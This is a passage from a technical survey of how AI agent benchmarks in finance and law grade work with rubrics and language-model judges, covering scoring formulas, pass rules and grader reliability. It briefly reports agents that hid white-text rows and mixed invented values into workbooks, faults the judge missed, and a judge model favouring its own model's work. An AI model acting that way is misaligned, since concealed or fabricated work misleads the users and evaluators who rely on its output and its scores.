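Task-specific rubrics can also name errors that would be particularly damaging. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law questions, each with 10 to 30 yes/no criteria for grading a chat answer. The experts who wrote the criteria gave each one a nonzero whole number of points from −10 to 10. To make the scores more consistent, they first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" (8 to 10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then a number within it.

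With $w_i$ for the points and $I_i$ equal to 1 if the statement is true of the answer and 0 if not, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

An answer can score below zero, but the average over all questions has a floor of zero.

This formula is sensitive to wording. Suppose a rubric has two desired points worth 10 each and an error worth −5. An answer that makes one of the two points and commits the error scores (10 − 5)/20, or 25%. If the writer had instead awarded 5 points for avoiding the error, the same answer would score 10/25, or 40%. For comparisons between categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues therefore use a second version:

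$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i - N}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i - N}, \qquad N = \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i.$$

In the example, $N$ is −5, so the score is (5 + 5)/(20 + 5), again 40%. The second version always gives the score the rubric would give if every penalty were rewritten as a reward. Their headline scores still use the first version.

The rubric writers also had to avoid repeating a criterion, so that an answer would not lose points twice for one mistake. The buyout rubric doesn't prevent this, so an answer can lose points on six items for a single pasted interest line.

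### Code, ranges and a judge in one score

Lu and colleagues showed that professionals disagree too much for one analyst's workbook to serve as an answer key. Their benchmark, GAUGE (July 2026), uses different grading methods for different kinds of question. It has 56 items, each scored 0 (fail), 1 (pass) or 2 (excellent), and converts these scores to 0, 60 and 100 points. Code grades 29 items, numerical rules grade four, and a judge grades the other 23, such as whether the revenue forecast follows real economic drivers. The judge grades each item five times, and the majority score counts, with ties going to the lower score.

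Two of the four rules compare the agent's figure with a range taken from professional practice. For a value $v$ and a range $E$, the item score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } v \text{ is in } E,\\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is in the widened range but not in } E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The widened range extends $E$ by half its width on each side. For the discount rate, $E$ is the overlap of two ranges. The first is the rate in a professional's workbook for the same company, widened by 3.74 percentage points, a measure of how far analysts of the same company can differ. The second runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of rates used in the industry. If the overlap is 7.5% to 10.5%, the widened range is 6% to 12%. An agent that uses 10% then earns 100 points, one that uses 11% earns 60, and one that uses 13% earns none.

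Another of the four rules fits poorly with the benchmark's premise because it compares the agent's forecast profit margin with a single hidden figure derived from one analyst's workbook. Full credit requires a match within 1.5 percentage points or 8%. Partial credit makes the comparison less strict, requiring a match within 4 points or 20%.

The total is an average of averages, limited by any gate that the workbook fails:

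$$\tilde{\Phi} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{areas}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{skills}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{items}}\ \phi(s), \qquad \Phi = \min\Bigl(\tilde{\Phi},\ \min_{g}\kappa_g\Bigr).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the item's points, and $\kappa_g$ is the highest total allowed after failing gate $g$. The formula averages items within each skill, then skills within each of five areas, then the areas. Items that don't suit the company are left out. For a bank, a valuation based on dividends replaces the discount-rate items.

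The eight gates cover failures such as an unbalanced balance sheet, a forecast made of pasted numbers, the use of information from after the valuation date, and citations that don't lead to a source. If a workbook fails several gates, the lowest cap applies. An agent that produces no valid workbook gets zero for the task, so it cannot raise its average by finishing only the easy tasks.

Averaging averages gives items weights that nobody chose directly. In an area with four skills, an item carries 2.5% of the score if its skill has two items and 1% if its skill has five. These differences seem to matter a lot in GAUGE. Items checked by code have no "excellent" level and can earn at most 60 points, so a plain average over all 56 items could not exceed about 79, but senior analysts averaged 88.3. If the published formula is complete, the code-checked items must carry less than 30% of the weight,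 although they are more than half of the items.

### Hundred-point scales and rubrics written by language models

Some benchmarks for long reports let the judge award a number of points for broad qualities instead of answering yes or no. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) grades financial research reports with a separate 100-point rubric for each task. Each rubric has four to six dimensions, divided into a total of 12 to 16 sub-dimensions worth six to eight points each on average. Financial experts draft the rubric, a language model refines it, and at least three other experts review it.

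The rubric score $S_{\text{expert}}$ makes up most of the final score:

$$S = 0.8\,S_{\text{expert}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{source}}.$$

$S_{\text{citation}}$ is the percentage of cited statements that the linked page supports, and $S_{\text{source}}$ measures how authoritative and recent the sources are. A report with 70 for analysis, 90 for citations and 80 for sources gets 56 + 9 + 8 = 73. If none of its citations supported the text and the judge took no points off the analysis, it would still get 64, which is a mild penalty for a report that nobody could verify.

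In *ICBCBench*, a language model only polishes what experts have written. In *FIRE* (2026), by contrast, several language models propose a rubric with a scale of 1 to 5 for each question, another model combines the proposals, and experts edit the result.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, go further and create individual rubrics without an expert. They argue that expert rubrics for individual finance questions are costly and go out of date because new filings change which figures are correct. A public rubric also sets one standard for everybody, while institutions differ in their compliance rules, their data and what they consider material.

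In their system, experts write reusable guidance once, covering matters such as which evidence counts and how to divide points. Software then produces a rubric for each new question in several steps:

1. An agent lists what the question asks for, and code divides 100 points equally among these requirements.
2. A second agent researches the expected values. It may use only sources from before a cutoff date and calculations that it has run as code, and it never sees the answers that the rubric will grade.
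3. A reviewer built on a different company's language model reopens every source and recalculates every value.
4. Another agent reviews the whole rubric and can move points between rows. Code accepts the change only if the points still add up to 100 and the rows for requested results keep more than half of them.

The requirements get equal points before the research because an agent that weighted them at that stage would tend to search for what it already expected to matter. The last step can correct the split. In a rubric about the retailer QVC, the two debt ratios that the question asked for and a figure needed to calculate them started at 25 points each. The reviewing agent raised each ratio to 30 and lowered the figure to 15.

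When the evidence supports more than one convention, this system's rubric lists an accepted value for each, and an answer passes if it follows one of them consistently. A buyout rubric could treat circular interest the same way instead of requiring a toggle. The main risk is that an expected value is wrong and nobody notices, because a person steps in only when an automatic check fails. Using language models from two companies reduces that risk, but both could misread the same filing.

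### Passing everything or adding up points

A weighted sum allows good work in one place to make up for a fault in another. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, rule that out. They ask 70 questions about existing workbooks and data files, and grade the text of the answer against 791 yes/no criteria, between 3 and 30 per question. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them. With $A_i$ for the set of attempts at question $i$ (at most five) and $r_{ia}$ for the share of criteria that attempt $a$ meets, an agent's result is

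$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{70}\sum_{i=1}^{70} \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbf{1}[r_{ia}=1].$$

The last term is 1 for a perfect attempt and 0 otherwise. The best agent, based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 38.3%.

In 39 of the 70 rubrics, one criterion requires the answer to include every item in a set, and another forbids items outside it. One question is which codes in a clinical data dictionary identify patients who have been housebound for over four weeks or have arthritis. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and no wrong ones. It met four of the seven criteria, so a plain average would give it 57%. But a researcher who relied on the answer would miss the patients recorded only under the other five codes.

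When scores are averaged, an agent can also earn credit for doing nothing. About a third of the *GDP.xlsx* criteria (263 of 791) only forbid an error or apply only if the answer mentions something, so an empty answer meets them. An empty answer still passes no question, because every rubric also requires some content. The problem is larger in MBABench-2.0, where an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%.

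The designs handle passing in different ways:

| Benchmark | Grader's decision | Combined score | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues | Yes or no, 105–126 times | Weighted sum with fixed category shares | Correct final answers and few other violations |
| BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues | Yes or no, about 150 times | Share of points earned | Every critical criterion, or a minimum score |
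| APEX-v1-extended, Benchek and colleagues | Yes or no, about 15 times | Share of criteria met | None |
| PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues | Yes or no, 10–30 times | Points minus penalties | None |
| GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues | Yes or no, 3–30 times | Share of criteria met | Every criterion |
| GAUGE, Lu and colleagues | 0, 1 or 2, up to 56 times | Average of averages | None, but gates cap the score |
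| ICBCBench, Li and colleagues | Points for 12–16 sub-dimensions | 80% rubric, 20% citations and sources | None |
| FinAutoRubric, Lee and colleagues | Yes or no for each row | Share of 100 points | None |

Requiring work to meet every criterion is practical only for short rubrics. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 57% chance of meeting all 11 criteria in an average *GDP.xlsx* rubric and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of meeting all 150 in a typical BankerToolBench rubric.

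Lau and colleagues therefore require only the critical criteria for a pass. Bankers checked that failing any one of these would make the work unfit to send to a client. Even so, the best agent, based on GPT-5.4, passed 2% of tasks and the others passed 1% or none, so the results hardly distinguish the agents. Lau and colleagues also set a pass mark on the total score, chosen to match bankers' opinions of which deliverables needed at most light edits. The same agent passed 16% of tasks by that rule.

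Poeltl and colleagues instead set their allowance for violations separately at each importance level. With their judge's false positive rate, $p = 0.0182$, and independent errors, the chance that a perfect workbook passes is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{perfect}) = \prod_{i=1}^{4}\ \sum_{j=0}^{k_i} \binom{N_i}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N_i-j}.$$

$N_i$ is the number of judged criteria at level $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of violations allowed there.

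| Importance | Judged criteria ($N_i$) | Violations allowed ($k_i$) | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 0.984 |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 0.974 |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 0.990 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 0.997 |
| All four levels | 109 | | 0.946 |

In the first row, the chance of no false complaint is $0.9818^{11} = 0.817$, and the chance of exactly one is $11 \times 0.0182 \times 0.9818^{10} = 0.167$. The chance of at most one is therefore 0.984, and multiplying the results for the four rows gives 0.946. This figure would be different if false complaints came in clusters, for instance because the judge overlooked a whole worksheet.

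The allowance also lets a workbook pass with eight real violations if they fall at the right levels, so Poeltl and colleagues treat their pass rates as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks. A workbook with one wrong final answer fails even if it is otherwise flawless, with a score of 89.6. The only fully correct workbook on the daily accounts task failed because it had two ultra important violations.

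The argument for strict passing is that professionals need work that is safe to use, which a high average does not guarantee. Lu and colleagues likewise call workbooks whose balance sheets do not balance unusable, rather than merely weaker. Summed scores can show progress before an agent is able to pass any task. Poeltl and colleagues report a weighted score because many agents pass no tasks, and Lau and colleagues value partial credit for training as well as for comparing agents. Some benchmarks use both methods. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a companion to *GDP.xlsx* for PDF documents, ranks agents by strict passes and uses the average share of criteria met for closer analysis.

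The choice of scoring method can also change how far apart agents appear. Vals AI gives agents the same tasks in two forms. In one, they fill in a template, and every cell must match the key. In the other, they build the workbook from scratch, and a rubric gives partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.5 by 42.5 points on the templates (80.8% to 38.3%) but by 5.3 points on the workbooks from scratch (72.6% to 67.3%). Part of the difference between these gaps may come from the work itself, since fitting numbers into someone else's layout is a different skill from designing one.

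## What measurement theory predicts about tiers and weights

Rubric designers choose weights and tiers mostly by professional judgment, but these choices affect how far apart two graders' totals can be. Educational researchers worked out most of the arithmetic decades ago for exams and essays. A designer can use it to estimate which disagreements will cancel out over a long rubric.

### The parts of a score

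Suppose grader $g$ scores deliverable $d$ for the $r$th time, and item $i$ has weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score is

$$X_{dgr} = T_d + L_g + \sum_i w_i\, e_{dgi} + N_{dgr}.$$

$T_d$ is the deliverable's true quality, defined here only as the average score all qualified graders would give it. $L_g$ is the grader's leniency. The item-level error $e_{dgi}$, a percentage of the item's points, covers misreadings the grader would repeat, such as treating a correct cash sweep as broken. $N_{dgr}$ is the run-to-run noise, which changes each time the same grader grades the deliverable again from scratch.

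Classical test theory, the older approach, combines everything except $T_d$ into one error term. Separating the sources of error is useful because they need different remedies. A longer rubric reduces the effect of item-level errors, and repeated grading reduces noise, but neither corrects leniency.

### The effective number of items

If the item-level errors are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma_e$, their contribution to the total has a standard deviation of

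$$\sigma_e\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i P_i\right)^2}{\sum_i P_i^2}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the number of points for item $i$, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of items. It equals the actual number when all items are worth the same and falls as the points become concentrated in a few items. The small invented rubric with items worth 30, 15 and 5 points has 2.2 effective items.

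The buyout rubric by Krumdick and colleagues has 37 items and 940 points, and the squared points add up to 26,550. The effective number of items is $940^2/26{,}550$, or about 33, so the uneven weights reduce it only slightly. If, for illustration, each item's error has a standard deviation of 20% of its points (6 points on a 30-point item), the total's error has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{33.3}$, or about 3.5 percentage points.

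Scores for parts of the rubric are less stable. The investment memo has seven items and an effective number of 6.2, so the same assumption gives its score a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

Long lists can also have fewer effective items than they contain. MBABench-2.0 applies up to 126 criteria to a workbook, but one of them carries 10.36% of the score. That alone limits the effective number of criteria to 58, even if the rest had equal weights.

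None of this corrects for leniency, because a grader who scores every item too high by 10% of its available points produces a total that is 10 percentage points too high, however many items the rubric has. *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, a forum post, recommends having a language model score a dozen or two criteria and averaging the results. This should make scores steadier, but the post notes that their accuracy still depends on the quality of the criteria.

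### What extra gradings remove

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, estimates the variation from each source and predicts the effect of adding graders or tasks. Brennan (1992) works through an invented example in *Generalizability Theory*, in which people write essays on several prompts and several raters score every essay. The table shows the variance from each source for one essay scored by one rater and for an average over three prompts and two raters.

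| Source of variance | One prompt, one rater | Divide by | Three prompts, two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' ability | 0.25 | nothing | 0.25 |
| Difficulty of prompts | 0.06 | prompts | 0.02 |
| Leniency of raters | 0.02 | raters | 0.01 |
| Writers doing better on some prompts | 0.15 | prompts | 0.05 |
| Raters favoring some writers | 0.04 | raters | 0.02 |
| Raters being stricter on some prompts | 0.00 | both | 0.00 |
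| Everything else | 0.12 | both | 0.02 |

Prompt difficulty and rater leniency shift every writer's score equally, so they do not affect a ranking. The remaining error is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. When scores are compared with a pass mark, difficulty and leniency also count as error, so the error rises to 0.12 and the corresponding coefficient falls to 0.68.

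Reliability also depends on what would change if someone repeated the exercise. If the prompts would stay the same, a writer's strength on those particular prompts counts as real ability instead of error, and the reliability for ranking rises to 0.88. A rubric's items normally stay fixed too, so high reliability doesn't guarantee that another equally sensible rubric would rank the workbooks in the same order.

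The Spearman-Brown formula is a simpler tool from classical test theory. It predicts the reliability $\rho_k$ of a measurement $k$ times as long as one with reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.50 will raise its reliability to 0.67. But the formula assumes that the extra length reduces all the error. In Brennan's example, it predicts that doubling the number of prompts would raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The correct figure is 0.82, because the same two raters grade the added prompts and still favor the same writers.

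The same mistake is easy to make when a judge grades a file several times. Suppose leniency has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across judges, repeated item-level errors contribute 3.5 points, and run-to-run noise contributes 2. With $n_g$ judges who each grade $n_r$ times, the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_I^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{n_g n_r},$$

where $\sigma_L$, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_N$ are those three standard deviations. For rankings in which the same judges grade every file, $\sigma_L$ drops out.

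| Gradings averaged | Error in a score | Error for ranking | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 6.4 | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| One judge, five times | 6.2 | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| Five judges, once each | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.98 |

The last column assumes that the files' true quality has a standard deviation of 13 points. Starting from a reliability of 0.91, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.98 for five gradings. That is right for five judges but far too high for five runs of one judge, because averaging those runs removes only noise. Averaging five judges won't remove an error they all share, such as each scoring 10 points too high.

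Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit in comparisons of chatbots. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt setups) on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the comparison can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how much individual judges favor particular systems. On questions from MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot test, this ceiling was 0.60.

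By the same formula, three judges would be enough for a reliability of 0.8 if the number of questions were unlimited. Anand calculated that 25 judges would be needed with 30 questions, so adding judges can't easily make up for a shortage of questions either. The ceiling also depends on who is on the panel. Anand had deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798, and on the other three sets of questions it rose above 0.8.

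Anand's judges gave each answer one overall rating. A detailed rubric may leave less room for such preferences, but running an agent on more tasks would not remove any that remain.

Judging an agent rather than a single file still requires more tasks, and grading one buyout workbook on thirty-seven items doesn't replace testing the agent on a second buyout. In Brennan's example, writers' uneven performance across prompts causes almost four times as much variance as raters' preferences for particular writers. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, likewise report that large numbers of tasks are needed to reliably measure schoolchildren's achievement in mathematics and science, or job performance in the military.

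### Why reliability depends on the files

Reliability depends on how large the error is relative to the differences between the files, so the same grader can look reliable on one set and unreliable on another. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the example of a test whose reliability is 0.50 in one group and 0.87 in another group whose scores have twice the standard deviation.

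*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed that a reliability coefficient can mislead when read as a measure of the judge. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes/no items, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have received almost the same coefficient as the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

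The correlation of 0.986 between Krumdick and colleagues' annotators needs the same caution. The 20 agent-built deliverables that people graded in that study scored between 35% and 81%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the correlation refers to totals like these, each annotator's independent error was only about 1.5 points, which would make the 20% error per item assumed above too pessimistic for those annotators. But the same error would produce a correlation of about 0.8 among files whose quality had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is closer to the situation when comparing leading agents.

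### Tiers compared with pass/fail

If a debt schedule is about half right and the rubric item for it is pass/fail and worth 30 points, one grader may award 30 points and another none. If the item has tiers of 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, the graders are more likely to choose 20 and 10, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 10.

The disadvantage is that four tiers have three boundaries instead of one, so more work falls close to a boundary. Suppose the true quality of the schedules is spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, and each grader independently misjudges it by 3 points, up or down with equal odds. The pass mark is 15, and the tier boundaries are 5, 15 and 25. Graders disagree whenever a boundary lies between their two estimates.

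| Scoring | Graders misjudge by | Exact agreement | Average gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 3 points | 90% | 3.0 | 90 |
| Four clear tiers | 3 points | 70% | 3.0 | 30 |
| Four vague tiers | 7 points | 50% | 6.3 | 90 |

With clear tiers, the graders disagree three times as often, but each disagreement is a third as large, so the average gap stays the same. The average squared gap falls by two thirds. Because the variances of independent errors add up, the squared gap determines how much the totals differ, so over many such items the typical difference between totals falls by about 42%. A designer who looked only at exact agreement would reject the clear tiers, because graders disagree more often with them.

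In the third row, vague boundaries cancel the gain. If the tier descriptions are so unclear that graders misjudge the work by 7 points instead of 3, the squared gap returns to 90 and exact agreement falls to 50%. Some descriptions in the buyout rubric could have this effect, such as those for numerical accuracy, where rounded figures might earn either 40 points or none.

Tiers don't reduce differences in leniency between graders either. If one grader consistently judges the work 3 points more harshly than another, their scores will differ by 3 points on average under both schemes. With pass/fail scoring, the harsher grader occasionally deducts an extra 30 points, while with tiers they more often deduct an extra 10.

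Uneven steps between tiers also weaken the benefit. If the steps are worth $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ points on an item worth $P$ points, and work is equally likely to fall near any boundary, the squared gap is $\sum_k d_k^2/P^2$ of its pass/fail value. This fraction is a third for the cash sweep, which has three equal steps. It is 72% for the memo's item on returns, which awards 30, 5 or 0 points, so that item behaves much like a pass/fail item.

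The first step down is 10 points on four of the rubric's eleven 30-point items, 15 on two, 20 on four and 25 on one. Over all 37 items, the squared steps add up to 11,200, compared with 26,550 if every item were pass/fail. The tiers should therefore reduce the typical difference between graders' totals by about 35%, if graders read them as clearly as they would a single pass mark and never differ by more than one tier. The benefit is probably smaller for good work, because most disagreements will be about the top step, which is usually the largest.

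Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when a judge graded chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded criteria. On those four, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. The criteria covered different qualities, so the scale may not explain the whole gap. The judge also tended to choose the extreme levels, and if a judge ignores the middle tiers, a tiered item becomes pass/fail again.

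### What classroom research found

*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) covered 20 articles. The reliability studies tended to show that rubrics can lead graders to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and clear, appropriate language was a central concern in the validity studies. These findings fit the prediction that tiers help only if graders read the boundaries in nearly the same way.

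Classroom research offers less guidance on the best format. A guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) says analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, are often more accurate for individual students. Holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, seem easier and cheaper for large-scale assessments. According to the guide, rubrics most commonly have three to five levels.

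Brookhart (2018), in *Appropriate Criteria*, found that most rubrics studied in higher education were analytic, typically with four or five levels. The type and quality of a rubric were unrelated to a study's results, but every study described positive outcomes, which left little variation that a better format could explain. Using four or five levels is therefore a convention rather than a proven optimum.

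The arithmetic gives the convention some support. With equal steps, going from two levels to four removes two thirds of the squared gap at two levels, while going from four to six removes only another 13% of it. Graders also have to tell the extra descriptions apart, which becomes harder as the steps get smaller.

Training graders could reduce leniency and item-level error, because people who score the same sample files and discuss the results learn where others draw the boundaries. Training could also teach them all the same mistake, which would improve their agreement without making their scores more accurate.

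### Errors that move together

The estimate of 3.5 percentage points assumes that a grader's errors on different items are independent. If every pair of item errors has a correlation of $c$, the standard deviation of the total becomes

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

With $\sigma_e$ at 20% and 33 effective items, a correlation of 0.1 between item errors doubles the standard error of the total score to 7.1 percentage points. At that correlation, adding more items could not reduce it below 6.3. Errors become correlated when a grader's general impression of a workbook makes them slightly generous on every item, even if they are not lenient on average.

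More often, the correlation will affect a group of connected items. In the invented buyout workbook, the pasted interest line affects six items together worth 155 points. If both graders notice it and deduct the same points, the workbook loses many points for one fault, but the graders still agree. If only one notices it, their scores may differ in the same direction on all six items. If errors on those items always move together, the six act like a single item worth 155 points. The effective number of items then falls from 33 to 19, and the standard deviation of the total rises from 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points.

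Correlated errors can also make a reliability coefficient look better. In Zhu's experiment, independent errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered KR-20 from 0.523 to about 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered by question and within answers, which kept the coefficient at 0.522. Almost all of these errors came from wrongly accepting missing elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove more error than adding many new lines.

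## Experts and language-model judges grading the same work

The calculations so far relied on an assumed rate at which graders misjudge an item. Several benchmark developers have measured this rate by having two experts, or an expert and a language-model judge, grade the same work with the same rubric. Their headline figures appear to differ widely, from a correlation of 0.986 between graders in one study to a kappa of 0.589 in another, largely because the studies compared different things.

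### Two or three annotators per deliverable

Krumdick and colleagues had people grade three deliverables for each of the ten tasks that finance professionals had completed: one from a professional, one from an agent based on GPT-5.4 and one from an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Grading took more than 2.5 hours per task on average, so they used a language-model judge for the full set of tasks.

Colleagues with finance degrees and two to three years' experience of working with financial data graded the 20 agent-built deliverables. They had mostly built templates rather than whole financial models. Two of them scored each merger, lender and discounted cash flow deliverable, and three scored each three-statement and buyout deliverable, for a total of 48 scorecards. A finance analyst guided them and checked the scorecards afterward. The graders' scores correlated at 0.986 with each other and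 at 0.965 with a lead expert's.

For 20 deliverables and independent graders, the usual 95% interval around 0.986 runs from 0.96 to 0.99, so the small sample is not the main weakness of these figures. It does limit how far the result generalizes, because it covers only two companies or deals per type and two agents.

The figure is also less extreme than it sounds. By the earlier estimate, each annotator's error was about 1.5 points, so two annotators' totals would typically differ by about 2 points. On the buyout rubric, about four one-tier disagreements in random directions would produce that difference. The annotators would then agree on 33 of the 37 items, or 89%, which is similar to the agreement rate among experts in the item-by-item audits below.

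That estimate assumes that the correlation is between total scores, which Krumdick and colleagues do not specify. If they correlated the points for single items, the figure would be much weaker evidence of agreement, because graders tend to award more points on a 50-point item than on a 10-point one. Suppose Grader A awards 40, 10 and 10 points on three items worth 50, 20 and 10, and Grader B awards 50, 20 and 5. They disagree on every item, but their scores correlate at 0.94.

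The correlation probably doesn't measure agreement about the gate either. The published table has a special color for deliverables that failed the gate, but all 30 scores are above 35%, so either nothing failed or the scores don't reflect the gate. If the graders disagreed about the gate on just one average-scoring deliverable out of 20, an otherwise perfect correlation would fall to about 0.67.

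More seriously, the annotators did not work independently. They shared one analyst's guidance, and the same analyst reviewed their scorecards. If one annotator awards 30 points for a cash sweep, another awards 20, and the analyst persuades the first to change to 20, the disagreement disappears from the scores. Krumdick and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the correlations before or after this review. The figures therefore show how consistently a supervised team can apply the rubric, and two graders without shared guidance or review would probably agree less.

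### Different graders for people and agents

The correlation of 0.965 doesn't show whether the graders were equally lenient, and a difference in leniency could affect the study's main result. A finance expert graded the ten human-built deliverables, while the annotators graded the agents' work. The professionals averaged 77.2%, the GPT-5.4 agent 70.9% and the Opus 4.6 agent 61.8%. If the finance expert was 6.3 points more generous than the annotators, that would explain the professionals' entire lead over GPT-5.4.

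Krumdick and colleagues argue that a gap of about 6 points matters because it often reflects systemic failures in a workbook. Ten tasks are too few to establish a gap of that size, even with perfect grading. GPT-5.4 outscored the professional on three of the ten, and the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −2 to 14 points. The 15-point gap between the professionals and Opus 4.6 is much harder to attribute to chance or to a generous grader.

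If the same people had graded all 30 deliverables without being told who built each one, that would have removed most of this doubt. But it would have been expensive, and experienced graders might have recognized the agents' work anyway.

### A judge with and without the rubric

Krumdick and colleagues then tested a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools for reading Excel files and looking up company filings. In one version, they gave it the rubric one category at a time. In the other, they had it give a single score from 0 to 100, using a short prompt written by someone without financial expertise. The prompt described six score bands and listed four criteria: accurate data, completeness, working formulas and presentation.

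The judge's scores correlated with the human graders' at 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it, though the 95% interval around 0.627 is wide, from 0.26 to 0.84. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so predictions of them based on the judge's scores would typically miss by 12.7 points without the rubric and 10.1 with it. The rubric helps, but the judge's score is still a rough guide to the human score for any single deliverable.

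It is hard to tell which part of the rubric helped, because the two versions differ in the detail of the criteria, the expertise of the person who wrote them, and whether the judge gives one score or many. The human graders also used the rubric, so some of the improvement may come from telling the judge the standard they had applied. That is still useful to anyone who accepts the rubric, but it doesn't show that the judge became better at recognizing good financial work.

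Even with the rubric, the judge scored work much higher than the human graders did. Its average is higher in every row below, although the averages are not directly comparable because people graded two tasks of each type and the judge graded all five.

| Type of financial model | GPT-5.4, people | GPT-5.4, judge | Opus 4.6, people | Opus 4.6, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 75.3 | 92.0 | 74.3 | 89.4 |
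| Three-statement | 61.5 | 76.9 | 52.1 | 76.2 |
| Buyout | 69.4 | 85.7 | 55.7 | 79.6 |
| Lender | 73.7 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Discounted cash flow | 74.6 | 97.4 | 59.9 | 91.7 |
| All | 70.9 | 87.5 | 61.8 | 83.0 |

The judge seems to be more lenient toward some agents than others, so its leniency would not cancel out in a ranking. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 9.1 points in the human grading but by only 4.5 in the judge's. On discounted cash flow workbooks, GPT-5.4 averages 97.4, so a better agent could score only slightly higher. Comparing the judge's scores for agents with human scores for professionals would be even more misleading, because GPT-5.4 would appear to outperform the professionals by 87.5 to 77.2.

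One plausible cause is that the agents' worst faults were hard to see, so the judge missed them and did not deduct points. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard Excel feature, and others mixed invented values with correct ones.

Krumdick and colleagues also report signs of self-preference, in which the judge favors work from its own language model. The judge gave the Sonnet 4.6 agent an average of 84.0, a point above the larger Opus 4.6, and they left Sonnet out of one analysis because of this possible bias. People graded work from only GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the published averages can't show how much of Sonnet's 84.0 was undeserved.

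### Checking verdicts one by one

Poeltl and colleagues compared a language-model judge's individual verdicts, rather than its totals, with those of experts. The experts, three finance practitioners and a modeling-competition veteran, graded 12 workbooks from four agents of varying ability, with the reference solution at hand. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts. It missed 11.1% of the violations they found and wrongly reported a violation on 1.82% of the satisfied criteria.

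These rates imply about 216 real violations, of which the judge missed 24, and 936 satisfied criteria, of which it wrongly flagged 17. A judge that approved everything would have matched 81% of the verdicts, so raw agreement somewhat overstates how well this judge did. Cohen's kappa from the same counts is 0.88, still the highest figure in any of these audits.

Seventeen false complaints is a small sample for setting a pass rule. Even if the errors are independent, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. At 2.9%, a perfect workbook would pass about 83% of the time rather than 94.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the verdicts come from 12 workbooks, and mistakes within a workbook may be related.

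Poeltl and colleagues also tested the judge on planted faults. For each of the 109 judged criteria, a task's author prepared a clean workbook and a copy with one clear but not obvious violation. Over three runs, the judge missed 3.4% of the violations and made one false complaint in 327 verdicts. The right answer is certain when faults are planted, so the test doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. But planted faults seem easier to find than real ones, since the judge missed over three times as large a share in the agents' own workbooks. The team had also adjusted the judge's setup after early runs of this test, which tends to improve the result.

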